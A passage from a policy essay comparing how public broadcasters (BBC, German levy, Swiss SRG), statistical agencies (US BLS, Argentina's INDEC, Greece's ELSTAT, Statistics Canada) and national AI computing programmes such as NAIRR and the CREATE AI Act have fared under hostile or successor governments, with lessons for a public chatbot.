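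Other assessments of Hungary's public media reforms are more guarded. In *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), the Committee to Protect Journalists warns that the opportunity will be lost if one party's control replaces another's. Serdült, in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia* (2026), thought the plans looked good on paper but left rules that a few political appointees could abuse. The president of the Hungarian journalists' association wanted media professionals to hold a majority on the new board, but they have three of the nine seats, and the governing party needs only two allies to win a vote.

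Using force solves the immediate problem but sets a precedent. Answering one purge with another might restore the kind of truce between parties that de Figueiredo modelled, but only if the side that carries out the second purge then accepts rules that limit its own power. Tisza's rules will face their first real test when the public news embarrasses a Tisza minister, and another when Tisza loses an election. M1's first new bulletin, on 20 August, opened with the inauguration of President András Baka, a critic of Orbán, but that was the obvious lead story, so it doesn't show whether the channel favours Tisza.

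A new government could correct a slanted public chatbot more cheaply and quietly than it could reform the public broadcasters' newsrooms in Budapest or Warsaw, but a later government could take political control of the chatbot again just as quietly.

### Britain's ten-year charter

The BBC operates under a royal charter, which ministers draft and the monarch grants, usually for about ten years. The current charter began in 2017 and ends on 31 December 2027. Because ten years is twice the maximum length of a parliament, most governments never get to rewrite the charter. But it expires unless the government of the day renews it, so the BBC, unlike an agency with a permanent legal basis, would lose its legal basis if politicians did nothing.

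Born and Lewis warn in *Public service media*, a collection of papers that the British Academy commissioned to inform the charter review, that under the current rules the BBC could disappear within one parliamentary term. No government has let that happen in about a century. Voters of all the main parties have relatively high trust in the BBC, and this trust has probably protected it better than the charter has.

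Between charter renewals, ministers can exert considerable influence over the BBC through funding and appointments. They set the licence fee, and in recent years they froze it while giving the BBC more to do. The audience group Voice of the Listener and Viewer calculated that public funding for the BBC's services in Britain fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2024. Some of the fall reflects households that stopped paying because they watch other services, but the freezes were political decisions that governments made without changing the charter. The BBC still operates after this gradual decline, whereas the American CPB lost all its funding in one vote.

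Ministers also choose the BBC's chair, several other board members and the leadership of its regulator, Ofcom. In November 2025 the director general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned after criticism of how a documentary had edited a Trump speech. Born and Lewis describe a public debate over whether political appointees on the board had pushed them out. Labour had been in office for sixteen months, but suspicion fell mainly on people the Conservatives had appointed. Because board members serve fixed terms, the previous government's influence had lasted into the next one, as in Hungary but on a far smaller scale. Ministers' role in appointing the board made the suspicion plausible, whether or not it was fair.

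The government opened its review with a consultation paper in December 2025 and received more than 110,000 responses. By the start of December 2026 it had not yet published a White Paper with firm proposals. The Lords committee asked for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach and wanted the government to fund any new duties, according to UK Parliament's *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach* (2026). A committee of MPs warned of managed decline in UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). Hibbs (2026), in *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*, reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a Commons committee on 30 November that "we haven't made a decision" about the licence fee. Speculation that people who only use streaming services might have to pay had already prompted a petition with 600,000 signatures.

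Some campaigners want to remove the charter's expiry date. The British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*, from a coalition of civil society groups, calls for a permanent BBC free of government influence. Under a permanent charter, a hostile government would have to act openly to end the BBC, and ministers could not use renewal to bargain over money or coverage. Governments could still review the BBC's duties every ten years without putting its existence in question.

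A permanent charter would give the BBC only limited protection. A later government could amend or revoke it, and a majority in Parliament could override it by law. Ministers would also keep their powers over the licence fee and appointments, which are the ones they have actually used. There is also a democratic objection, since the regular charter renewal deadline is one of the few occasions when the public can argue about what the BBC is for.

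The BBC charter review is a test of the theory that governments protect public bodies when they expect to lose power. The next general election is due by August 2029, so the new charter should be in force before any change of government. Reform UK, the populist party led by Nigel Farage, promised in 2024 to abolish the licence fee. If fear of a successor shapes decisions as Moe and de Figueiredo describe, a worried Labour government should favour a permanent charter, an independent body to set the funding and fewer ministerial appointments. A government mainly concerned with household bills would put off the funding decision, as Burnham's government has done so far. The government could still propose stronger protections in the White Paper.

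### Germany's levy and its sixteen parliaments

After the Second World War, West Germany's occupiers designed its public broadcasting so that the central government could not control it. The federal states, or Länder, are responsible for the broadcasters. In 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from starting a television company that his government would control.

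Since 2013 nearly every household in Germany has paid a broadcasting levy, whether or not it owns a television. In their chapter of Born and Lewis's collection, Annika Sehl and Natascha Zeitel-Bank report that the levy was €18.36 a month in August 2025 and raised about €8.74 billion in 2024. Collecting it cost just over 2 per cent of that revenue. The money never enters a government budget, so a finance minister cannot divert it.

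The broadcasters estimate what they will need for the next four years, and a commission of independent experts, the KEF, checks the estimates and recommends a levy. The heads of the sixteen state governments then agree on the amount, and all sixteen state parliaments must approve it. Because the KEF's calculation is published, politicians who want a lower levy have to argue against it.

Germany's system for funding public broadcasters has failed at the last step, when all sixteen states must ratify an increase. In 2020 Saxony-Anhalt, a small state, did not ratify an increase of 86 cents a month that the other fifteen had accepted. The broadcasters went to the Constitutional Court, which put the increase into effect in 2021. The states then failed to adopt the increase for 2025 recommended by the KEF, the commission that assesses the broadcasters' funding needs, and the broadcasters sued again.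 Requiring unanimity makes it very hard for one party to seize control, but it also lets one state freeze funding for all the broadcasters, and frozen funding buys less each year that prices rise.

The states have drafted a treaty under which the KEF's recommendation would take effect automatically unless a set number of them object. The states' inaction, which now threatens the broadcasters, would then protect them. The states had not ratified the treaty when Sehl and Zeitel-Bank wrote. A state can also withdraw from the broadcasting treaties, and the far-right AfD has promised to do so in any state it governs.

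Germany also failed to keep party politics out of appointments. In 2009 the board of ZDF, the national television broadcaster, refused to renew the contract of its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, although the director general wanted to keep him. Conservative politicians on the board, led by Roland Koch, the state premier of Hesse, had organised the majority against him. Two states challenged ZDF's governing rules in the Constitutional Court.

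Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in March 2014 that politicians and others close to the state could hold at most one-third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a public broadcaster, down from about 44 per cent. It also barred governments from having a decisive say in who represented the churches, unions and other social groups that fill the remaining seats. It reasoned that the state must not be able to control a broadcaster that is supposed to scrutinise it, even when the politicians involved come from several parties.

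On that reasoning, Hungary's new board looks weak. Parties will nominate six of its nine members, though the nominees need not be politicians. The German limit is easier to copy than the conditions that made it work. Brender still lost his job, and the correction took more than four years and came from a court that both main parties obeyed. In Poland, by contrast, each side has dismissed the tribunal's rulings when they came from the other side's judges.

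Germany's sixteen state governments share control over public broadcasting. Because they have different elections and coalitions, a hostile new government in any one state is less dangerous. CERN's many funders give it similar protection. Shared control also slows decisions, and waiting years for a budget increase hurts a computing centre more than a broadcaster because the centre's chips go out of date.

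### Money, trust and the Swiss votes

The British Academy's collection covers Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Born and Lewis conclude that public broadcasters do best when they have stable, long-term funding and when decisions on money and senior appointments are made at arm's length from government. In a two-year study of Canada and 17 other countries, Jessica Johnson and Emma Wilkie found that the countries that spend the most on public media also tend to have the highest public trust in it.

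Trusted public broadcasters usually have support across party lines. In Sweden, 57 per cent of people who call themselves clearly right-wing have high trust in the public television company, and 68 per cent think it very valuable. Only supporters of the far right trust it much less, and they trust every public institution less. British surveys show a similar pattern.

The direction of causation is uncertain. Good funding may produce good programmes, which win trust and make budget cuts politically damaging. But rich countries with high general trust can also afford generous broadcasters and rarely elect governments that want to attack them. Born and Lewis allow for both possibilities when they write that support for trusted broadcasters "tends to involve or helps to create" political consensus. They are also advocates for public broadcasting, and their country chapters leave out Hungary,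 Poland and the United States, where the consensus broke down. Their evidence is therefore more useful for describing healthy broadcasters than for explaining how threatened ones survive.

Most of the countries compared have given up licence fees. The Nordic countries moved to taxes, which are fairer to poorer households but give governments more chances to interfere. Finland has the strongest protection because its broadcasting tax goes into a fund outside the state budget that the government cannot spend on anything else. In the Finnish chapter, Minna Horowitz and Hannu Nieminen caution that ministers can still apply financial pressure indirectly. Spain replaced advertising with state money and levies on commercial broadcasters, streaming platforms and telecoms companies, but the levies may bring in less when those firms do badly or move abroad. In Australia, parties have politicised both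 the funding and the senior appointments.

A levy on data centres, like the one Senator Warren proposed, could fund public AI much as Spain's levies fund public broadcasting, but it would tie the service's income to the success of its private competitors.

Swiss voters can decide how their public broadcaster, the SRG, is funded. The SRG is an association with regional member societies, and Josef Trappel and Tales Tomaz argue in the British Academy collection that these roots in civil society helped it win two referendums. In the second, in 2018, more than 70 per cent voted against abolishing the household fee. On 8 March 2026 voters rejected a milder proposal, backed by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, to cut the fee from 335 to 200 francs a year and exempt businesses.

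A referendum takes the biggest decision away from whichever party governs next, and it forces a broadcaster to keep the support of people who may not like its news. The Swiss referendum did not completely protect the SRG, the country's public broadcaster. Before the vote, the government decided by decree, without a public vote, to lower the fee in steps to 300 francs by 2029, partly to weaken the case for the larger cut on the ballot.

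## Statistical agencies

Bias is easier to prove in official figures than in television bulletins, because employers also report jobs to tax offices, shops display their prices, and foreign institutions examine national accounts. Governments have damaged statistical agencies by removing their directors and by making their figures false, but the two do not always happen together. Some agencies have continued to publish sound figures after losing their directors, while others have kept their offices and monthly releases after the figures stopped being true.

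### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles American figures on jobs and prices. Hours earlier the bureau had reported only 73,000 new jobs for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the numbers were "rigged". Joe Biden had nominated McEntarfer, but 86 senators, including JD Vance, voted to confirm her, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The law gives commissioners a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so Trump did not have to prove his claim to dismiss her.

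The dismissal broke with a long practice of presidents keeping commissioners chosen by the other party. Wake Up To Politics reports that a commissioner chosen by George W. Bush served three years under Barack Obama, and that one chosen by Trump served two years under Biden.

Trump's accusation does not fit the way the agency produces the jobs figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Employment Situation Report* and accounts by its staff describe these steps:

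1. Statisticians draw a sample of worksites from the tax accounts that employers hold for unemployment insurance. The sample covers about 30 per cent of jobs.
2. Employers report their staff numbers online, by telephone or in electronic files. In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected them through call centres in four cities, an office in Chicago and state agencies. For the unemployment rate, the Census Bureau, which belongs to a different department, interviews people in about 60,000 households.
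3. Software flags odd answers and staff go back to the employer. Analysts then look for errors in the estimates.
4. Economists prepare the release in locked offices that even cleaners may not enter, as Kosanovich and Maxfield (2014), in *Why economists take out their own trash before the monthly jobs report*, explained.
5. The commissioner sees the figures once they are final, approves the accompanying text and briefs the White House the day before publication.
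6. The agency revises each estimate twice as late replies arrive. Once a year it corrects the series against a nearly complete count of jobs from tax records.

To publish a false number, a commissioner would therefore need help from many people in several cities, and the number would later have to match tax records. Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017, said in Connecticut Public's *A former Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner on the firing* (2025) that the commissioner cannot open the systems that hold the data, and that tampering would bring resignations and whistleblowers. Former commissioners have a reputation to defend, but William Beach, whom Trump appointed in his first term, had also said in Axios' *Why U.S. jobs numbers get revised (no, it's not a conspiracy)* (2024) that nobody could fake the numbers. The revisions that angered Trump came from the sixth step.

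A commissioner has some influence over how data are presented. Treasury & Risk's *Changes don't come easy to the BLS* (2025) reports that Groshen added an average of recent months to one table, a change that took a few months. Larger reforms must go through the White House budget office. A subtler danger is that staff start to anticipate trouble. An employee of another statistical agency told Government Executive's *'The neutrality of the agency has been eliminated'* that the firing would be on people's minds during "hundreds of small judgment calls". The yearly count from tax records would expose a lasting bias in the jobs figures, but most surveys have no such check.

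### The replacement and the figures since

To lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025 after several Republican senators refused to meet him, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the agency since 2015 and was on loan to the White House. At his hearing in June, Matsumoto said that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data. In *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026), he also promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the agency would announce it beforehand.

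The Senate confirmed Matsumoto as commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. That morning the agency had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal, according to Mutikani's *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (2026). The agency has continued to publish bad news under Matsumoto. On 4 December, its *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported that employment fell by 6,000 in November and lowered the figures for the two previous months by 78,000. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 in November, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). These reports do not prove that every figure is right, but a government that controlled the figures would be unlikely to have chosen these.

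Publicity probably helped. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) counted 86 news outlets covering the dismissal within four days. It found only 11 articles, outside public radio, on the removal of Peggy Carr, who ran the National Center for Education Statistics, in February 2025. Investors and the Federal Reserve need the jobs figures every month, while few people outside education wait for school surveys.

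The education agency fared much worse. In March 2025 the administration dismissed all but three of its roughly 100 staff, and by July 2026 it had 12, according to *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). Congress had appropriated about $315 million for its work in 2025, but the Department of Education and the White House budget office agreed to spend $154 million. Of 74 studies and data tools that the association tracks, 25 are inactive. The agency still exists in law, and some of its best-known surveys continue, but a hostile government has shrunk it without asking Congress to close it.

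The BLS has also lost about a fifth of its staff since 2024. It has cut the sample for consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Mutikani notes that administrations of both parties had underfunded it for years, so hostility explains only part of the decline. During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, nobody collected the data for October's unemployment rate, the first such gap in the agency's history. The dismissal harmed public confidence in the figures more than it harmed the figures themselves. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in surveys for the association, the share of adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57 per cent in June 2025 to 52 per cent in September.

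### Argentina's false price index

Argentina's government kept its national statistics institute, INDEC, open but altered its inflation figures. In early 2007 it replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran INDEC's consumer price index. Officials had pressed INDEC to name the shops whose prices it recorded, although the law kept those names secret. The low figures hid inflation from voters and reduced what the government owed on bonds linked to the index. The same political movement stayed in office until December 2015, so the misuse came from an incumbent rather than a successor.

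The economist Alberto Cavallo compared online prices with official inflation figures in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013). His software recorded prices on the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries from October 2007 to March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, online prices rose at about the official rate. In Argentina, they rose nearly three times as fast as the official rate. Supermarkets don't sell housing or most services, but that was true in all five countries, so it cannot explain why only Argentina's figures diverged.

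Some provinces had their own statistical offices, which kept publishing price indexes that INDEC did not control. In 2011 the government fined private consultants who published higher inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then began announcing an average of the consultants' figures each month. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013.

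Mauricio Macri's government took office in December 2015, suspended INDEC's price index and told people to use those of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis in the meantime. INDEC published a new index in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. The repair took about six months, but nobody could recover the nearly nine years of missing prices. Some political pressure continued. In February 2026 INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned when Javier Milei's government postponed an updated version of the index.

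Outsiders could adapt Cavallo's method to a public chatbot by asking it the same political questions every day and comparing its answers with those of other models. They would have to start before a change of government to have earlier answers for comparison.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, suffered for making Greece's government deficit figures more accurate. The European Commission reported in January 2010 that Greek authorities had supplied incorrect data on the deficit, and Georgiou took charge of the new statistical authority, ELSTAT, that August. His office raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6 to 15.4 per cent of national income, and the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, accepted the result.

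Greek critics accused Andreas Georgiou, who headed the statistical agency ELSTAT, of exaggerating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that foreign lenders demanded. Prosecutors brought a felony charge in 2013. Judges rejected the case several times, but prosecutors revived it, and it ended only in 2019. In a separate case, a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence in 2017 for sending the figures to Eurostat without first asking ELSTAT's board to approve them. The European code of practice for statistics makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for such decisions, since the size of a deficit should be measured rather than decided by vote. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing, because its Supreme Court had not explained why it ignored his request to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

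The cases against Georgiou continued under governments of different parties, so rivalry between incumbents and their successors explains little of them. Eurostat's checks protected the figures but not him. Engineers who run a public model might face the same problem if they had to report that it performed badly or had given people false information.

### Canada's census and Britain's statistics authority

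Canada's long census form asks a sample of households about topics such as income, work and housing. In 2010 Stephen Harper's Conservative cabinet replaced the compulsory form with a voluntary survey, arguing that the state should not threaten to punish people for withholding private details. The cabinet could do this without a vote in Parliament. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, resigned that July after ministers implied that he supported the change.

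The response rate fell from about 94 per cent in 2006 to 69 per cent in 2011, even though Statistics Canada sent the survey to more households. The agency remained honest throughout, but it had less data to publish. It withheld results for 1,128 of 4,567 municipalities and similar areas because too few people had replied. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government restored the compulsory form in November 2015, the day after it took office, and about 98 per cent of the households that received it in 2016 responded.

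A law passed in December 2017 gave Canada's chief statistician a fixed term and authority over statistical methods. To override a decision on methods, the cabinet must issue a formal order and lay it before Parliament. The law did not guarantee the long-form census. De Figueiredo's model predicts that only weak parties protect public bodies this way, yet the Liberals had a majority and two years left before an election. Their opponents' recent behaviour may have mattered more to them than their own chances of losing.

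A statistical agency can have legal authority over its methods without controlling the computers it uses. Sheikh's successor, Wayne Smith, resigned in 2016 because Statistics Canada had to use computers run by a central government agency, which he thought gave that agency an effective veto over Statistics Canada's work. A public AI body could face the same difficulty if it controlled its model but a ministry controlled the data centre.

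Britain passed a law in 2007, without a crisis of this kind, that created the UK Statistics Authority. The authority began work in 2008. It oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and answers to Parliament instead of a minister. Its main way to challenge the misuse of statistics is to publish a letter. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, accused the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, of "a clear misuse of official statistics" over the claim that leaving the EU would free £350 million a week. The authority cannot punish a minister, so its letters work only on politicians who find them embarrassing.

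The arrangement has lasted through changes of government in 2010 and 2024, but it has not prevented bad statistics. In October 2023 the ONS suspended its main employment estimates because too few households were answering the survey. Parliament had protected the ONS from ministers, but a 2025 review by the former civil servant Robert Devereux blamed most of the office's recent problems on its own performance.

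### Tax and benefit records in immigration enforcement

American tax and benefit records provide the clearest support for the fear that a successor will reuse data. Unlike survey answers, these records exist so that officials can make decisions about named people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Objective and nonpartisan* explains that a federal law allows survey answers to be used only for statistics, with up to five years in prison for disclosing them. The laws on tax and benefit records contain more exceptions, which the Trump administration relied on.

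For years the IRS encouraged unauthorised immigrants to file tax returns by assuring them that their information would stay confidential. In April 2025 it agreed to share data with the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, and its acting head resigned over the agreement. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the disclosure had broken the law on taxpayer confidentiality and suspended the policy. In February 2026 an appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement in a different case.

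In June 2025 federal health officials gave immigration authorities records of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In August Judge Vince Chhabria stopped immigration officers from using data from the states that had sued. In late December he ruled that they could use basic details such as addresses, but not health information.

The Department of Agriculture demanded that states hand over names, addresses and Social Security numbers from their food benefit records. More than half of the states complied, and others sued. In October 2025 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the department from withholding money from the states that had refused and sued.

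In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that a member of the team had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The department said it had seen no evidence that the group had received any data.

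Where the records were held affected whether courts could act before officials shared them. Federal agencies already held the tax and Medicaid records, and officials had shared some of them before judges first ruled against it. States held the food-benefit records, and those that refused to hand them over could go to court first. A government planning a public health model could therefore leave patients' records in hospitals or regions and train the model there. This would be slower, but a later government would have no central file to seize.

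Rules made for statistics may also weaken. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce barred the Census Bureau from adding small random errors to its tables, a technique that helps prevent people from being identified from the figures. Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines the agency's authority under a 2018 law. Talking Points Memo's *Ex-Staffers Question Census Bureau Independence After Political Changes to Key Oversight Committee* describes concern about a Census Bureau committee that handles data privacy.

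### Law, professional practice and divided production

| Protection | Where it lay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US commissioner's four-year term | Law, with an exception | President ended it early |
| Commissioner sees only final figures | Agency practice and directives | No sign of a breach |
| Separate collectors and tax records for US jobs figures | Divided production | Still in place |
| Secrecy of Argentine shops' names | Law | Officials demanded the names anyway |
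| Argentina's provincial price indexes | Divided production | Gave outsiders a comparison |
| Canada's compulsory long form | Cabinet decision | Cabinet ended it without a vote |
| States' control of US food-benefit records | Law and divided production | Some states refused and won in court |

Treasury & Risk reports that few of the rules guaranteeing objective American statistics are in law. Most depend on directives and on staff who would object to violations. Job losses are therefore a political risk as well as a practical one, because newcomers are less likely to know which requests are improper. A new employment category also makes some federal officials easier to dismiss. Pierson and colleagues report that it covers about 8,000 people so far, including some statisticians in the White House budget office. Groshen fears that it will reach the statistical agencies.

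Divided production resisted falsification best, but it is expensive and depends on the parts staying separate. Bowen and colleagues point out that the 13 American agencies have no common budget for joint projects and may spend years negotiating access to each other's data. The administration has proposed moving the BLS into the Department of Commerce, which already contains the Census Bureau. Economists have discussed a merger for decades because it could improve the figures, but it would put both halves of the jobs report under one cabinet secretary.

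A public chatbot normally lacks this division because one operator controls the model, its instructions and the tests. A government could give the testing to a separate body and require the operator to publish every change to the instructions in advance, as the BLS does with its methods. Neither rule would stop a determined successor, but staff, journalists and opponents would learn of any interference sooner.

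## National computing programmes

Some public computing programmes have already gone through a change of government, so they provide more direct evidence about this layer of public AI than broadcasters or statistical offices do. Labour inherited Britain's programme from the Conservatives in 2024, and Donald Trump inherited the American one from Joe Biden in January 2025. Both programmes still exist, but Britain's was delayed by most of a year, and the American one has never received close to the funding its designers requested.

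### An American pilot that outlived its executive order

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing time, datasets and access to AI models. It has no large machine of its own. Federal agencies and companies contribute resources, and researchers apply for them through a single website.

A law enacted in the last weeks of Trump's first term created a task force to design the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and the task force reported in January 2023. That October, Biden's executive order on AI required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, to start a pilot within 90 days. The pilot opened in January 2024, and Axios (2024) reported that it would last two years.

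After the 2024 election, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* that Trump's first term had mostly been an effort to undo what came before, and that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would be dead on 1 January 2025 unless Congress acted. Congress did not act, but the NAIRR pilot continued even after Trump revoked Biden's AI order that January, as ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* points out. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" way to operate NAIRR.

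The NSF's AI research infrastructure pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. The NSF is instead making it permanent, and in September 2026 announced an operations centre to run it, led jointly by the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. The pilot served more than 400 research teams in its first 18 months, and the NSF put the total at over 800 projects when it announced the centre. In 2025, 14 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits backed the pilot, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

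NSF's call for bids to run the centre, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), provides for one award of up to $35 million in total for up to five years, which averages at most $7 million a year over five years. News reports disagree about the cost, and Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* mistakenly gave it as $35 million a year. The September 2026 announcement gave no sum, so the final award may be smaller.

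Under the terms of the NSF's call, the centre may not acquire or operate the hardware that researchers use, run research projects or choose which resources to fund. It coordinates what others provide. Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when the call went out, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*, and an NSF spokesperson said that the agency's normal appropriations would cover the centre. The task force had estimated that a full version would need $2.6 billion over its first six years, or about $430 million a year, FedScoop reported in 2023. That estimate includes computing that partners now donate, so it isn't directly comparable with the call's figure of up to $35 million. Still, the programme Trump inherited was so much cheaper, with companies paying for part of it, that its survival is weak evidence of whether a new president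 would have kept the one its designers wanted.

Lambert, who had used the pilot himself, described his share as "nowhere near a major amount of compute". He still thought the pilot's approach was better than having the government train its own model, which he expected would send most of the money to Nvidia and leave the expertise with a few people.

### Who decides what the machines are for

A president who leaves NAIRR open can still influence what researchers do with it. An NSF office oversees the operations centre, and continued funding depends on the centre's performance, the money available and "NAIRR priorities", which the NSF and its partner agencies set. The first review comes 24 months into the award, which will be around the presidential election of November 2028 if the award began when the NSF announced it.

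The US administration has already narrowed the research funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) while keeping the computing infrastructure. From April 2025 the NSF cancelled hundreds of grants after the cost-cutting team DOGE judged them too concerned with diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reports that some of the cancelled grants were for work on detecting deepfakes and on other aspects of AI. Researchers who lose the grants that pay their staff can make little use of free computing.

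Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that when she first saw the public computing pilots, she wondered how researchers would stay independent of the governments paying for them. Her group usually worries about corporate influence. She wanted safeguards, but did not want researchers to refuse the money. The call for bids provides for a user forum with an elected chair and board, where researchers can give their views but cannot veto decisions.

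### What the CREATE AI Act kept and dropped

NAIRR depends on the NSF's ordinary budget and on a Biden executive order that Trump has repealed, so its supporters want to establish it in law. Their bill, the CREATE AI Act, was first introduced in July 2023. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, but it went no further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. According to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025), the purpose was to keep NAIRR's support available after the repeal. Four senators, two from each party, introduced their own version in April 2026.

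The sponsors presented the 2025 bill as frugal, saying that private donors would supply cloud computing, data and models, and that NAIRR would need no "massive new federal expenditure". The bill set no level of funding. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), the Computing Research Association, which represents university computer science departments, attributed both features to the budget climate under Trump. It warned that if Congress provided no money, the NSF would have to fund NAIRR by taking money from other research, and that donations were unlikely to make up the difference.

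The political climate explains how the bill was promoted better than it explains the bill's wording. U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), the Senate version from Biden's presidency, also specified no funding amount and already let NAIRR accept contributions in kind from agencies and "other entities". It also required that NAIRR's primary purpose be research. That requirement is weaker than it sounds because it appears in the clause on fees, and both versions let employees of federal agencies use NAIRR if they can show that their mission requires it. The heads of the NSF and the White House science office can also add new categories of user.

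The substantive changes are in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which the committee approved on 25 June 2026.

| Subject | 2023 Senate bill | June 2026 House text |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of NAIRR | Within one year | Only if the NSF's director judges the pilot a success |
| Oversight | Steering subcommittee of federal agencies, chaired by the White House science office | NSF's director, in coordination with an existing committee |
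| Priority for computing time | A significant share for work on topics such as safety, privacy and civil rights | None |
| Under-represented groups | Wider access for them is one of the aims | Not among the aims |
| Staff of the operating body | No nationality rule | Citizens, nationals or permanent residents |

Most of these changes remove things that Republicans disliked in Biden's AI policy, though some older language survives, including a review of NAIRR's resources for concerns about ethics and civil liberties. The 2023 bill's priority for safety and civil rights research would have bound even a president who thought such research a waste of time. The 2026 text drops that priority and leaves the decision to whoever runs the NSF, under this administration and the next Democratic one alike. The new condition on the pilot's success is more worrying for anyone who wants NAIRR to be secure.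 Because the president chooses the NSF's director, an unfriendly government could use the condition to decline to establish the programme that the law was meant to protect.

The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. Obernolte said the reason was fear that advanced research would happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At the same meeting the committee unanimously backed a bill for the centre that began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, with a new name and an authorised $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the idea, saying nobody yet knew the right amount.

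LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists the committee's vote as the last action on the CREATE AI Act, and the full House had not voted by early September. If both chambers do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time. CRA expected the bill to need to be part of a larger package. Obernolte hopes to use his draft framework with the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would also override many state AI laws. That would give NAIRR a way through Congress, but it would tie a bill nobody opposes to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

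Fear of the successor explains this history poorly. Twenty-six of the House bill's 35 sponsors are Democrats, and they are asking Congress to entrench a research programme that a Republican president currently controls. A party that feared what its opponents would do with public computing would be unlikely to do that. The pattern is closer to de Figueiredo's weak party, which protects a programme because it cannot rely on winning elections to defend it. The senators' reasons, given in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), are competition with China, access for universities outside the largest companies and, from the Republican Mike Rounds, Trump's action plan. Rounds was also among the senators who objected to federal shareholdings in AI firms, so that objection was not to public AI as such.

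Industry opposition is also a poor explanation for the hesitation. The NAIRR bill's supporters include the trade associations TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance. Their members have little reason to object, because the credits they donate introduce researchers to their products and NAIRR doesn't compete with them. Industry would respond differently to a public chatbot, which would compete with its products.

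The remaining explanations are cost and the low priority Congress gives to a small programme with no opponents, and the two are hard to separate. Congress has never rejected the $2.6 billion, since no version of the bill has included it.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In 2023 the American sponsors cited Britain's approval of a $1.1 billion public supercomputer as evidence that other countries were not waiting (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, 2023), but Britain had shelved the project a year later.

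In October 2023, the Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh as the site of an exascale machine, one able to make a billion billion calculations a second. The government promised about £800 million for the machine and a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource, the programme that includes Isambard-AI and Dawn. In August 2024, a month after Labour won the general election, the new government said it would not provide either sum. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the exascale machine.

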